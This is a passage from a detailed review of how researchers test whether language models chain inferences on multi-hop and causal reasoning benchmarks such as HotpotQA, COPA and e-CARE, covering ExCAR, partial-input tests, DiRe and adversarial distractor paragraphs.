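CEQ therefore measures word association. If "conductor" and "thermal" often go with "burnt", the explanation about copper will raise the score. "Copper is a bad thermal conductor" would score about the same, although it would make the burn harder to explain. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 explained why a doctor raised an infected patient's lysozyme by describing lysozyme as a chemical that the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces to kill bacteria. The human body makes its own lysozyme, so this is a poor account of the treatment, but its CEQ was 0.193, higher than the human explanations' average of 0.144.

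CEQ's correlation with the human judgments was 0.247, which is better than BLEU's 0.032 but still weak. Du and colleagues call it a Pearson correlation in the table but a Spearman correlation in the text. If it is Pearson, CEQ accounts for about 6% of the variation in the judgments. They also report two different CEQ scores, 0.105 and 0.035, for what appears to be the same GPT-2 model, since all its other scores are identical.

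Even a valid explanation is limited evidence of chaining, because the model already has the correct answer when it writes one. In a further experiment, GPT-2 chose a hypothesis and then explained its choice. Learning both tasks together raised its accuracy from 69.51% to 71.06%, so the explanations may have helped it learn. But because it wrote each explanation after choosing, the explanation could not have influenced that choice.

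### How ExCAR builds a chain

ExCAR is an attempt to put the missing steps back. Du and colleagues first built a large graph of events, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The English version draws on CausalBank, a collection of 314 million cause–effect pairs harvested from text. Suppose the premise is that a central bank starts quantitative easing (buying bonds to put money into the economy) and one candidate effect is that house prices rise. ExCAR scores this pair as follows:

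1. It finds the three events in the graph most similar to the cause and the three most similar to the effect.
2. It searches for paths from one group to the other, keeping at most eight intermediate events, such as "excess liquidity" or "investment demand increases".
3. It lists every chain that leads from the cause to the effect through these events.
4. A neural network estimates the strength of each link, between 0 and 1, given the links that come before it in the chain.
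5. It multiplies the strengths along each chain.
6. It turns these products into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the network's representations of the chains, and calculates a score from the average.

It then does the same for the other candidate and chooses the one with the higher score. In symbols, a chain with links r₁ to rₖ has the strength

s = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

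and its weight comes from the softmax function, which divides e^s by the sum of e^s over all the chains.

Suppose ExCAR finds two chains for house prices. The links through excess liquidity have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, and the links through investment demand have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. The chains have strengths of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Since e^0.72 is about 2.05 and e^0.30 is about 1.35, the chains' weights are 2.05 / 3.40 = 0.60 and 1.35 / 3.40 = 0.40.

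In ExCAR, a weaker chain keeps a lot of influence because strengths range only from 0 to 1, so one chain can get at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With two chains, even one that is certainly broken keeps a weight of at least 0.27. If ExCAR finds only one chain, that chain gets a weight of 1 however weak it is. The strengths also enter the chain's representation, so the network can learn to discount weak links that way, but it doesn't have to.

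The answer also doesn't have to depend on the intermediate events. Each chain's representation includes the original cause and effect, so the network could learn to evaluate that pair directly and mostly ignore the events between them.

### What ExCAR's results support

Du and colleagues compared ExCAR with BERT, which sees only the cause and effect, and with three simplified versions of their own method:

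| Version | COPA | C-COPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ExCAR | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Link strengths ignore earlier links | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| Intermediate events in one sequence, without separate chains | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| Every link has a strength of 0.5 | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| BERT, no intermediate events | 73.4% | 74.5% |

The COPA scores support only weak conclusions. The test set has only 500 questions, so each score has a margin of error of almost four points either way. BERT's score also varies with how researchers train it, from the 64% that Dalal and colleagues obtained to the 75.4% that Gao and colleagues obtained. That spread is about twice ExCAR's lead over BERT.

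C-COPA's test set is more than three times as large, so the seven-point lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. The most useful comparison is with the version that receives the same intermediate events as one sequence. It scores 4.4 points lower than full ExCAR, which suggests that the links and their order matter. A stricter check would replace the intermediate events with ones from an unrelated question. If accuracy stayed the same, the improvement would have to come from the network's design rather than the chains.

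Accuracy on C-COPA generally rose as the number of intermediate events used as evidence increased from zero to three, but fell when there were more than four, probably because the search had started to return irrelevant events.

Three experts also rated the link strengths for 200 C-COPA questions on a scale from 0 (unexplainable) to 2 (explainable). ExCAR's strengths averaged 1.43, compared with 1.25 when they ignored earlier links and 0.95 when they were all set to 0.5. The experts judged only whether the strengths looked reasonable, not whether ExCAR's answers depended on them.

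Du and colleagues offer ExCAR's stability as further evidence that it uncovers the causal mechanism. They made small changes to the numbers that represent the input words, chosen to cause as many errors as possible. ExCAR lost less than a point on each dataset, while BERT reportedly lost 9.9 points on COPA and 10.1 on C-COPA. BERT's reported losses don't match the accuracy table, where its score fell by 11.9 points on COPA, from 73.4% to 61.5%, and by 11.8 on C-COPA. For the version of ExCAR whose strengths ignore earlier links, the reported loss on COPA is 1.8 points, but the scores differ by only 0.2.

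Correcting the figures would make BERT look worse, so the errors don't undermine the claim that ExCAR is more stable. But this stability is not evidence of chaining, because the changes leave the events the same and a system can pass without using any intermediate step. The version with every link set to 0.5 was almost as stable as full ExCAR, losing 0.7 and 1.0 points, although it had no information about which links were strong.

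Xiong and colleagues tested ExCAR on a harder task, judging whether a causal chain still holds after one more link is added. They adapted ExCAR by treating the last event as the effect and all earlier events as the cause. ExCAR was right on 69.8% of the English chains and 62.6% of the Chinese ones, compared with 69.2% and 63.8% for BERT. The published precision and recall imply that about 66% of the English chains hold, so always answering "yes" would have been nearly as accurate as either model on those chains. ExCAR's extra events helped it choose between two outcomes but did not help it find where a chain breaks.

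### When sound links make an unsound chain

ExCAR's graph is useful only if its links can be combined. Du and colleagues justify combining them on the grounds that causation is transitive: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They cite *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (Hall, 2000) in support.

In a standard counterexample from the debate around that article, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder passes overhead, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

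Hall does defend transitivity, but gives up the idea that one event causes another whenever the second would not have happened without the first. In the boulder story, the hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, so each link passes that test. Anyone who accepts both the test and transitivity must therefore count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* later separated two meanings of "cause": dependence, as in the test above, and production, in which the cause brings about the effect or helps to do so. On Hall's account, only production is transitive.

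The boulder creates both the danger and the reaction that removes it. Other counterexamples work differently, and McDonnell (2018), in *Transitivity and proportionality in causation*, distinguishes three kinds. In a "mismatch" case, the two links concern different aspects of the middle event. For example, throwing potassium salts into a fireplace turns the flames purple, and the purple fire then sets the curtains alight. The salts changed the fire's colour, but its heat lit the curtains. This matters for a graph like ExCAR's, which joins events with similar descriptions and could easily merge "purple fire" and "fire" into one event.

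Ordinary news text contains similar traps. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow, 2023) observes that people would say the Cold War stayed peaceful in spite of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, not because of them. Yet a program could build a plausible chain from the missiles to the negotiations they prompted, and from those negotiations to peace.

Scoring chains link by link can miss such failures. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models filled in the steps between a cause and an effect. One measure was the share of adjacent pairs that count as causal, which the researchers acknowledge does not fully account for problems such as scene drift and threshold effects.

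ExCAR partly addresses this problem by letting the strength of a causal link depend on what came before it. Du and colleagues give the example of a fever, which is hardly ever life-threatening when it comes from a cold but often is when it comes from septicaemia (blood poisoning). A system that gave the link from fever to mortal danger a single strength would treat both patients alike. If both illnesses lead to fever with a strength of 0.9, and the next link has a strength of 0.01 after a cold and 0.5 after septicaemia, the chains have strengths of 0.009 and 0.45. The same mechanism could in principle weaken the link from swallowing salt water to dehydration for the swimmer who swallows too little to become dehydrated.

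Multiplying also makes long chains weaker, so four links of 0.8 give only 0.41. This fits some intuitions about responsibility. *Graded Causation and Defaults* discusses a legal case in which a lit match ignited a cask of rum, the rum burned a ship, the loss of the ship ruined an insurance executive, and the executive committed suicide. The law does not hold whoever lit the match responsible for the death.

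Neither feature solves the boulder example. If a boulder is coming, the hiker will very probably duck, and if a boulder is coming and the hiker ducks, the hiker will very probably survive. Both links are strong even given the earlier events, so their product is high. Showing that the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive requires comparing the probability of survival with and without the boulder, and ExCAR's chain strength does not include that comparison.

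## Tests that withhold part of the input

HotpotQA, COPA and e-CARE normally provide models with the complete input. A tester can learn more by removing a part that the intended chain of inferences needs. If the model still answers correctly, the question did not require the whole chain.

If a model answers wrongly when part of the input is missing, it may have relied on the missing step, or it may have failed because the shortened input looks unlike its training data. These tests are therefore better at showing that a question doesn't need chained inferences than at showing that it does.

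### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that cannot combine paragraphs. It answers a HotpotQA question as follows:

1. It reads the question together with one of the ten paragraphs.
2. It proposes an answer and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer.
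3. It does the same for each of the other nine paragraphs, without carrying anything over.
4. It returns the answer from the paragraph that seems least likely to lack one.

This model scored 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored 69.76.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects. The intended chain goes from the reserve's paragraph to the bonobo, and then to its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the name without using the reserve's paragraph.

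People can use the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions written from bridge pairs, with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but withheld the other needed paragraph. The students scored 82.06 F1, while a different group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37.

To find out why one paragraph is so often enough, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

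| Type | Share | Example | What a reader can skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both hops | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | Nothing, because the context describes several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* | The film, because only one actress in the context held such a position |
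| Redundant evidence | 26% | The industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding | The second description, because the company had one founder |
| Single hop | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | Nothing, because one sentence contains everything |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% | | |

The HotpotQA team had classed 92% of the development questions as multi-hop. The two counts differ because the team considered only the reasoning a question calls for, while Min and colleagues also considered what the other paragraphs rule out. Better distractors could fix 35% of the sampled questions, but not the redundant or single-hop ones, so at most 62% of the sample could require both hops.

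These categories don't fully explain the students' 82 F1, since 27% of the questions needed both paragraphs. Some of the remaining score probably came from guessing between two or three suitable answers, from partial credit, and from things the students already knew.

The one-paragraph model keeps most of its F1 score even when most of the question is removed. When the researchers kept only five words, starting from the question word, its F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13. The same cut would reduce the Radiohead question to "When was the singer and", which doesn't name the band.

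The model did worse on comparison questions. It scored 54.46, close to chance, on the 45% that need two numbers or dates, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that a single paragraph can settle, such as which of two writers was from England. But withholding a paragraph shows only whether a question needs both facts, and comparison questions don't require a model to chain them.

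### Harder distractors

Min and colleagues then tried to replace the weak distractors with stronger ones. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that shared words with it and kept the eight that their model scored as most likely to contain an answer. Only about 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. It fell to 40.73 when the distractors also had to describe the same type of thing as the needed paragraphs, such as a person.

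Most of the improvement to the test disappeared after the model was trained on questions with the new kind of distractor. It then scored 60.10 on these questions and 58.42 on the version matched by type. It still read one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to chain inferences. It may have learned to recognise paragraphs that the search tends to add, or to use other cues in the question. The distractors were also harder for the original model than for the retrained one, because they were selected using the original model.

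Adding many more distractors didn't solve the problem either. The one-paragraph model scored 53.12 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two needed ones, and 39.12 when the two needed paragraphs weren't guaranteed to be included. Much of the difficulty of searching all of Wikipedia therefore comes from finding the evidence.

### Single sentences and bare answer choices

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, withheld even more of the input by having their model score each sentence separately. The model then had to pick a sentence that contained the answer. The stronger of two versions did so on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset with multiple-choice answers, it succeeded on 66.1%.

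One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. A model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find its head office. But a sentence in the context describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". That sentence repeats so much of the question that a model can find it by matching words.

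Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers. The 57.2% therefore somewhat overstates what a single-sentence reader could score on the real task.

Chen and Durrett also tested a model that received only the question and a list of candidate answers, without the text. It answered 59.7% of WikiHop questions correctly, a higher score than that of one published system that used the documents. They then made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. The model without the text scored 68.0%, and two models with the text scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. Random names are poor alternatives, since a question that asks for a city rules out every person on the list. But the experiment shows how much a list of choices can reveal about the answer, which matters for causal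 tasks because nearly all of them use one.

### Splitting the supporting facts

A one-paragraph model is deliberately limited, so what it can do doesn't show what an ordinary model does. Trivedi and colleagues therefore designed DiRe (short for "disconnected reasoning"), a test that can be run on any model that gives a confidence score with its answer.

For a question with context C and two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, the test works like this:

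1. Run the model on C without f₂. Call its answer a₁ and its confidence s₁.
2. Run the model on C without f₁. Call its answer a₂ and its confidence s₂.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.

If that answer is correct, the question meets the DiRe condition. The model never saw both facts together, so it cannot have used one to select or interpret the other.

Suppose f₁ identifies Yorke as Radiohead's singer and f₂ gives Yorke's date of birth. Without f₁, a model returns the only birth date in the context, "7 October 1968", with a confidence of 0.8. Without f₂, it finds no birth date and returns the year the band formed, with a confidence of 0.3. The test keeps the more confident answer, which is correct, so the model can answer this question by disconnected reasoning.

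If another paragraph gives a second singer's birthday, the context without f₁ contains two dates and nothing to show which is right. The model might return Yorke's with a confidence of 0.5. Without f₂, the second singer's birthday is the only date left, and the model might return it with a confidence of 0.6. The test keeps the second answer, which is wrong. It then counts a correct answer with the full context as evidence that the model connected the facts.

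A question with three supporting facts needs more runs, because a model might connect two of them and guess the rest. The test covers every way of dividing the facts into two groups and counts a success if the model succeeds on any division. With n facts there are 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions, so three facts give three divisions and four facts give seven.

To turn this into a score for a model, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of two F1 values for each question:

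disconnected score = min(F1 with the full context, F1 of the answer the test keeps)

Averaging this over the dataset gives the part of the model's F1 that it could get without connecting facts. Subtracting that part from the full F1 gives the test's estimate of how much comes from connected reasoning.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this measure, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, and the other 54.4 were available without doing so. A much simpler network based on HotpotQA's original baseline gained roughly as many points from connecting facts, although its overall F1 was about 12 points lower. When the researchers required both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led the simpler network by 14 points, 3 of which came from connecting facts.

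They also checked the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect information across paragraphs. Its F1 was 67.4, and the test correctly classed almost all of that score as disconnected.

Researchers can also use this method to measure a dataset, by training a strong model on the shortened contexts and seeing how high it scores. XLNet trained this way reached an F1 of 91.2 for identifying supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences, which is further evidence that listing the right facts doesn't require chaining them.

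In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues compared three datasets by withholding different parts of the input. They trained every model on about 20,000 questions from the dataset in question. The figures are answer F1:

| What the model does without | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All paragraphs but one | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The whole context | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
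| Each part of the supporting facts in turn (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Nothing (people) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that never saw the question scored 50.1, so the paragraphs alone are often enough to find the answer. MuSiQue is much harder to answer from partial input in every row of the table, partly because its builders filtered out questions that models could answer without an earlier step.

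### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model that doesn't connect facts has no reason to behave differently when one of them disappears. Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a second test, in which the model also has to judge whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. Each question comes in three versions:

- one without f₁, for which the right judgment is "insufficient"
- one without f₂, for which it is also "insufficient"
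- one with both facts but without a randomly chosen distractor, for which it is "sufficient"

Removing a distractor from the third version of the context keeps all three the same length. The model gets credit for its answer only if it correctly judges whether each context is sufficient, so a model that calls every context insufficient scores zero.

Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. If the first is missing, a model that only looks for a country gaining independence will still answer "India", and may choose a sentence about a war that began in 1950 as its other supporting fact. A model that compares the years will find that they don't match.

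The test made HotpotQA harder to solve by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting facts. An XLNet model trained to do as well as it could this way scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new version. The one-paragraph XLNet's score fell from 67.4 to 44.1.

The researchers checked whether two flaws in the test could have caused some of that drop. First, another paragraph might repeat the missing fact, which would make the label "insufficient" wrong, but people who examined 115 questions found this in only two. Second, requiring three correct responses might lower any model's score. To check this, the researchers made three versions of each question that each lacked a different distractor but kept both facts, and scores barely changed.

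A score of 40.7 is still high for a model that doesn't connect facts. Such a model can check separately for a sentence about the start of the Cold War and one about a country's independence, so its output depends on both sentences even though it never connects them.

MuSiQue has a similar version that pairs each question with a context that lacks the answer to one of its steps. Trivedi and colleagues found that the one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on this version, while the best model that could combine paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

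### Causal questions without the premise

COPA and e-CARE don't state the step between cause and effect, but a tester can still delete the premise. A model that sees only the two hypotheses has nothing to relate them to, so it should do no better than chance (50%).

In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on COPA in this way, and it scored 59.6%. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler. In COPA, the cues include very common words. The word "was" appears in just one of the two candidates in 55 of the 500 training questions, and that candidate is correct 61.8% of the time. When only one candidate contains "the", that candidate is correct only 38.8% of the time.

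The researchers split the test set to see whether such cues helped models that had the premise. They called a question "easy" if the model without the premise answered it correctly in all three training runs, and "hard" otherwise. That gave 190 easy and 310 hard questions. When given the premise, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones.

This gap doesn't prove that BERT used the cues, because the easy questions might be easier for other reasons. Kavumba and colleagues therefore made Balanced COPA, a training set in which the cues are useless. They gave every training question a twin with the same two candidates but a new premise that makes the other candidate correct, so every word appears equally often in right and wrong candidates. For example, one original premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the candidate causes are that someone bleached it or patched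 it. In the twin, the premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole.

| Model and training set | Easy | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

The test questions were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain why the gap closed. BERT must have been relying on the cues after its original training. It also did slightly better on the hard questions after training without the cues, so it could answer most of them some other way. Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions, which may have helped. When BERT was trained on only half of them, the gap was 4 points, still much smaller than the original 12.

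Du and colleagues filtered e-CARE for cues that give away the answer without the premise, and models that weren't shown the premise scored only 54.5% to 56.4% on it. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error with 4,264 test questions is about 1.5 points, so some cues remain.

A rough calculation shows how much these scores matter. Suppose a share c of questions contain a cue that always gives the right answer, and the model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

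a = c + (1 − c) / 2, so c = 2a − 1

The value of c is about 19% for COPA and 9% to 13% for e-CARE. Real cues are less reliable and spread over more questions, but on either dataset they can explain only a small part of a score of 80% or more.

Du and colleagues' e-CARE test, which withholds the premise, rules out cues within the hypotheses. But a model that sees the premise can still pick the hypothesis whose words go best with it, as "fire" goes with "burnt". The test is therefore too weak to support their conclusion that a model must understand the causal relationship to answer correctly. On COPA, older systems that only counted how often words occur together scored between 63% and 71%, and Kavumba and colleagues accept that it "can be largely solved with associative reasoning".

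### Questions without the context

For a large language model, withholding the paragraphs of a multi-hop question doesn't withhold the facts. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia, which most models have read. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, gave nine models the questions alone and scored the answers by exact match. These are their results for six of them, with the scores on HotpotQA with its context for comparison:

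| Model | HotpotQA, with context | HotpotQA, question only | MuSiQue, question only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 39% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 37% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 37% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 26% | 12% |

GPT-4o's score without the context was about three-fifths of its score with it. On MuSiQue, it matched 27% of the answers without the context, while a question-only model trained by the dataset's builders reached an F1 of 4.6. A dataset can therefore become easier to answer from memory as models learn more. The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher.

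Fang and colleagues treat these scores as evidence that the datasets leaked into the models' training data. A model may have seen the question with its answer and so need no reasoning, but there are other possible explanations. It may remember both facts from Wikipedia and join them, which is the latent multi-hop reasoning that some other benchmarks are designed to measure. It may also have guessed, since the question often reveals the type of answer and a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. A question-only score shows that the model didn't need the supplied text, but not which of these explanations is correct.

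Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, left the context unchanged, and allowed models to respond "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. The researchers attribute this to memory, but a shortcut in the context would produce the same result. If the context contains a single birth date, a model that just looks for a date will return it even when the question has changed.

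They also reworded questions without changing their meaning, expecting models that had memorised the originals to do worse. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score fell by 12 points, but Phi-4's rose by 5. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 33 points, while Phi-4's rose by 17. Memorisation can't explain the increases. The rewording probably changed how hard some questions were, so the drops are weak evidence of leakage.

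Question-only scores also depend on the instructions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) compared two ways of asking a model to answer without retrieved text. When the instructions didn't push it to guess, it gave no confident correct answers on any benchmark. When asked for its best guess, it recovered most of the full system's score on KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, but almost none on questions about company finances. A low question-only score may therefore mean that the model declined to answer from knowledge it would still use to choose an answer when given the context.

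Some benchmark builders now use question-only tests as a filter. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long case files, put 1,604 candidate questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files. It dropped any question that at least two of them got right, and its final set has 1,414. The models were told to abstain if they weren't confident, so the filter may miss questions they could have guessed. Later models may also know answers that these three didn't.

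### Whether a model uses the shortcut

A correct answer from partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the model takes it when given the full input. A model that receives only Yorke's biography may return the only date in the text. Given the sentence about Radiohead as well, the same model might first identify the singer, then look up his birthday, and arrive at the same answer.

This objection applies fully to the one-paragraph and one-sentence models, whose results don't show how other systems reach their answers. DiRe partly meets it, because it tests the model whose score is in question and counts only questions that the model also gets right with the full context. But it still relies on the model's behavior with some of the facts to infer how it uses all of them. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model may behave differently when part of the context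 is missing.

If a model chains inferences whenever it can and guesses well when it can't, DiRe will class much of its reasoning as disconnected, so XLNet's 17.5 points could be too low. The figure could also be too high if the shortened contexts confused the model and made it fail the test on questions that it normally answers by a shortcut. The researchers checked for this second problem by training the models on 1% or 5% of the shortened contexts, and the results hardly changed.

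The similar results for XLNet and the simpler network may also reflect HotpotQA more than either model. If only about a quarter of bridge questions need both hops, shortcuts are enough for most of them, and XLNet might have chained far more often than the simpler network without DiRe detecting it.

The Balanced COPA experiment gives better evidence of what a model uses, because it changes the training data instead of the input. When BERT was trained on data in which the cues no longer helped predict the answer, it lost its advantage on the questions that contained them. But only the companies that build today's largest models can retrain them on a balanced dataset.

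DiRe is harder to apply to those models because, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, it unfairly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact. This mattered little for XLNet, but a current model knows who sings in Radiohead. If a tester deletes the sentence naming the singer, the model can supply the name from memory and use it to find the right birthday. DiRe will count this as disconnected reasoning, even though the model completed the chain. The sufficiency test is less vulnerable, because a model can know the answer and still recognise that the text doesn't support it.

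## Tests that change the facts or the distractors in the context

Instead of withholding facts, researchers can keep the question and change, add or reorder the facts that come with it, so that the context still supports exactly one answer. A model that chains should then respond differently from one that only matches words. For the Radiohead question, the main options are:

| Change to the context | A model that chains | A model that looks for a birth date |
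| --- | --- | --- |
| Add another musician's birthday | Still gives Yorke's birthday | May give either date |
| Add another musician's birthday and make that musician Radiohead's singer | Gives the new singer's birthday | May give either date |
| Put Yorke's biography before the paragraph about Radiohead | Gives the same answer, but may find it harder | Gives the same answer |

### A copied paragraph with a false answer

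In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) made the first kind of change to HotpotQA. They read 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered without the first hop, usually because only one paragraph matched the last part of the question.

One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One paragraph names the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and another puts its headquarters in Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked. Jiang and Bansal's program, AddDoc, removes this shortcut:

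1. It copies the paragraph that contains the answer and replaces "Mumbai" with a similar word, "Delhi".
2. The copy now contradicts the original, so the program replaces the company's name with the title of a random Wikipedia article. The copy describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi.
3. A name that appears nowhere else would give the copy away, so the program also adds a document that mentions the Valencia Street Circuit.
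4. Each new document replaces one of the original distractors, which keeps the number of documents the same.

Nothing connects Warrier to the invented company, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions by hand and found no contradictions.

They tested two kinds of network. The one-hop model, based on HotpotQA's original baseline, compares the whole question with the text at once. The two-hop model focuses on different words of the question in two successive steps, and its training included finding the bridge entity. In the main test, each answer paragraph had four false copies. The figures are exact match:

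| Model | Normal training, original questions | Normal training, altered questions | Training with altered questions, original questions | Training with altered questions, altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop, also trained to find supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, also trained to find supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

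After normal training, the one-hop model lost about 16 points. On questions it got right before the change and wrong afterwards, 96.3% of its new answers included text from a false copy. The false answers therefore caused these errors, as one would expect with a model that matches words. The two-hop model still lost 13 points, so a network designed to take two steps doesn't necessarily chain inferences.

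### Whether retraining taught the models to chain

Training on altered questions recovered 11 of the 16 points the one-hop model had lost. The version that also learned to find supporting facts did almost as well on altered questions as on the originals. These models may have learned to chain inferences, or they may have learned to avoid the copied paragraphs because the names in them don't fit the text. For example, one copy uses the name of the Valencia Street Circuit, a racing track, where it doesn't fit, and wrongly places Delhi in the state of Maharashtra.

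Jiang and Bansal ruled out isolated names as one such cue, because models trained without step 3 did equally well on questions that included it. The retrained one-hop model also hadn't learned to recognise the copies reliably, since 95.4% of its remaining failures included text from one. When the number of copies per answer paragraph rose from four to eight, its score fell from 37.65 to 34.14, while the score of the version trained to find supporting facts fell only from 44.65 to 43.42.

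However, the same program made all the copies, so these checks can't show whether the models would avoid false answers written in another way. Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model, which cannot chain, also regained about two-thirds of its lost score after training on harder distractors. Because its recovery was about as large as the other models', such a recovery is weak evidence of chaining.

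### Whole false chains

AddDoc has little effect on larger language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three of these models on 2,000 AddDoc questions. F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B.

Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that the copies were too easy to dismiss because no other paragraph led to them. They therefore built false chains with two connected paragraphs. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games:

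1. They split the question in two: which arena hosted the team's home games, and how many people can that arena seat?
2. A program changed a detail in the first part, replacing "home" with "playoff".
3. GPT-4 invented an answer to the altered question, Maple Leaf Arena, and wrote a paragraph saying that the team played its playoff games there.
4. GPT-4 then wrote a second paragraph giving this arena a capacity of 4,500.
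5. The two paragraphs replaced two ordinary distractors.

The true chain leads to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. The false chain has the same structure, and only the word "home" rules it out. Each model reasoned step by step:

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with false chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
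| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4, two false paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |

The GPT-4 scores come from only 250 questions in total. With four false paragraphs, GPT-3.5 did much worse than its average in the table, falling from 78.5 to 43.1.

A model that answers "4,500" may well have chained inferences. It could have gone from the team to Maple Leaf Arena and from there to the capacity, but overlooked the word "home". The test is therefore a poor measure of chaining by itself. A more useful variation took the false paragraphs for some questions from two different chains, so they didn't connect. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points with connected paragraphs and 7.0 with unconnected ones. The losses were 15.6 and 12.8 for Llama-2-70B, 21.4 and 17.0 for Mixtral, and 24.0 and 25.2 for GPT-3.5.

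Performance dropped more for three of the four models when the false paragraphs formed a chain, which suggests that these models follow connections between paragraphs. But most of the drop occurred even without a complete false chain. The two conditions also used different questions, so the smaller differences may mean little.

Bhuiya and colleagues argue that the false paragraphs don't trouble people. Five people answered 49 questions, choosing from four or five options after reading only the relevant sentences. They averaged 70.6% accuracy, and a scoring rule that pooled their answers gave 84.6%. Nobody answered the same questions without the false paragraphs, so the study can't measure their effect.

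### Edited facts

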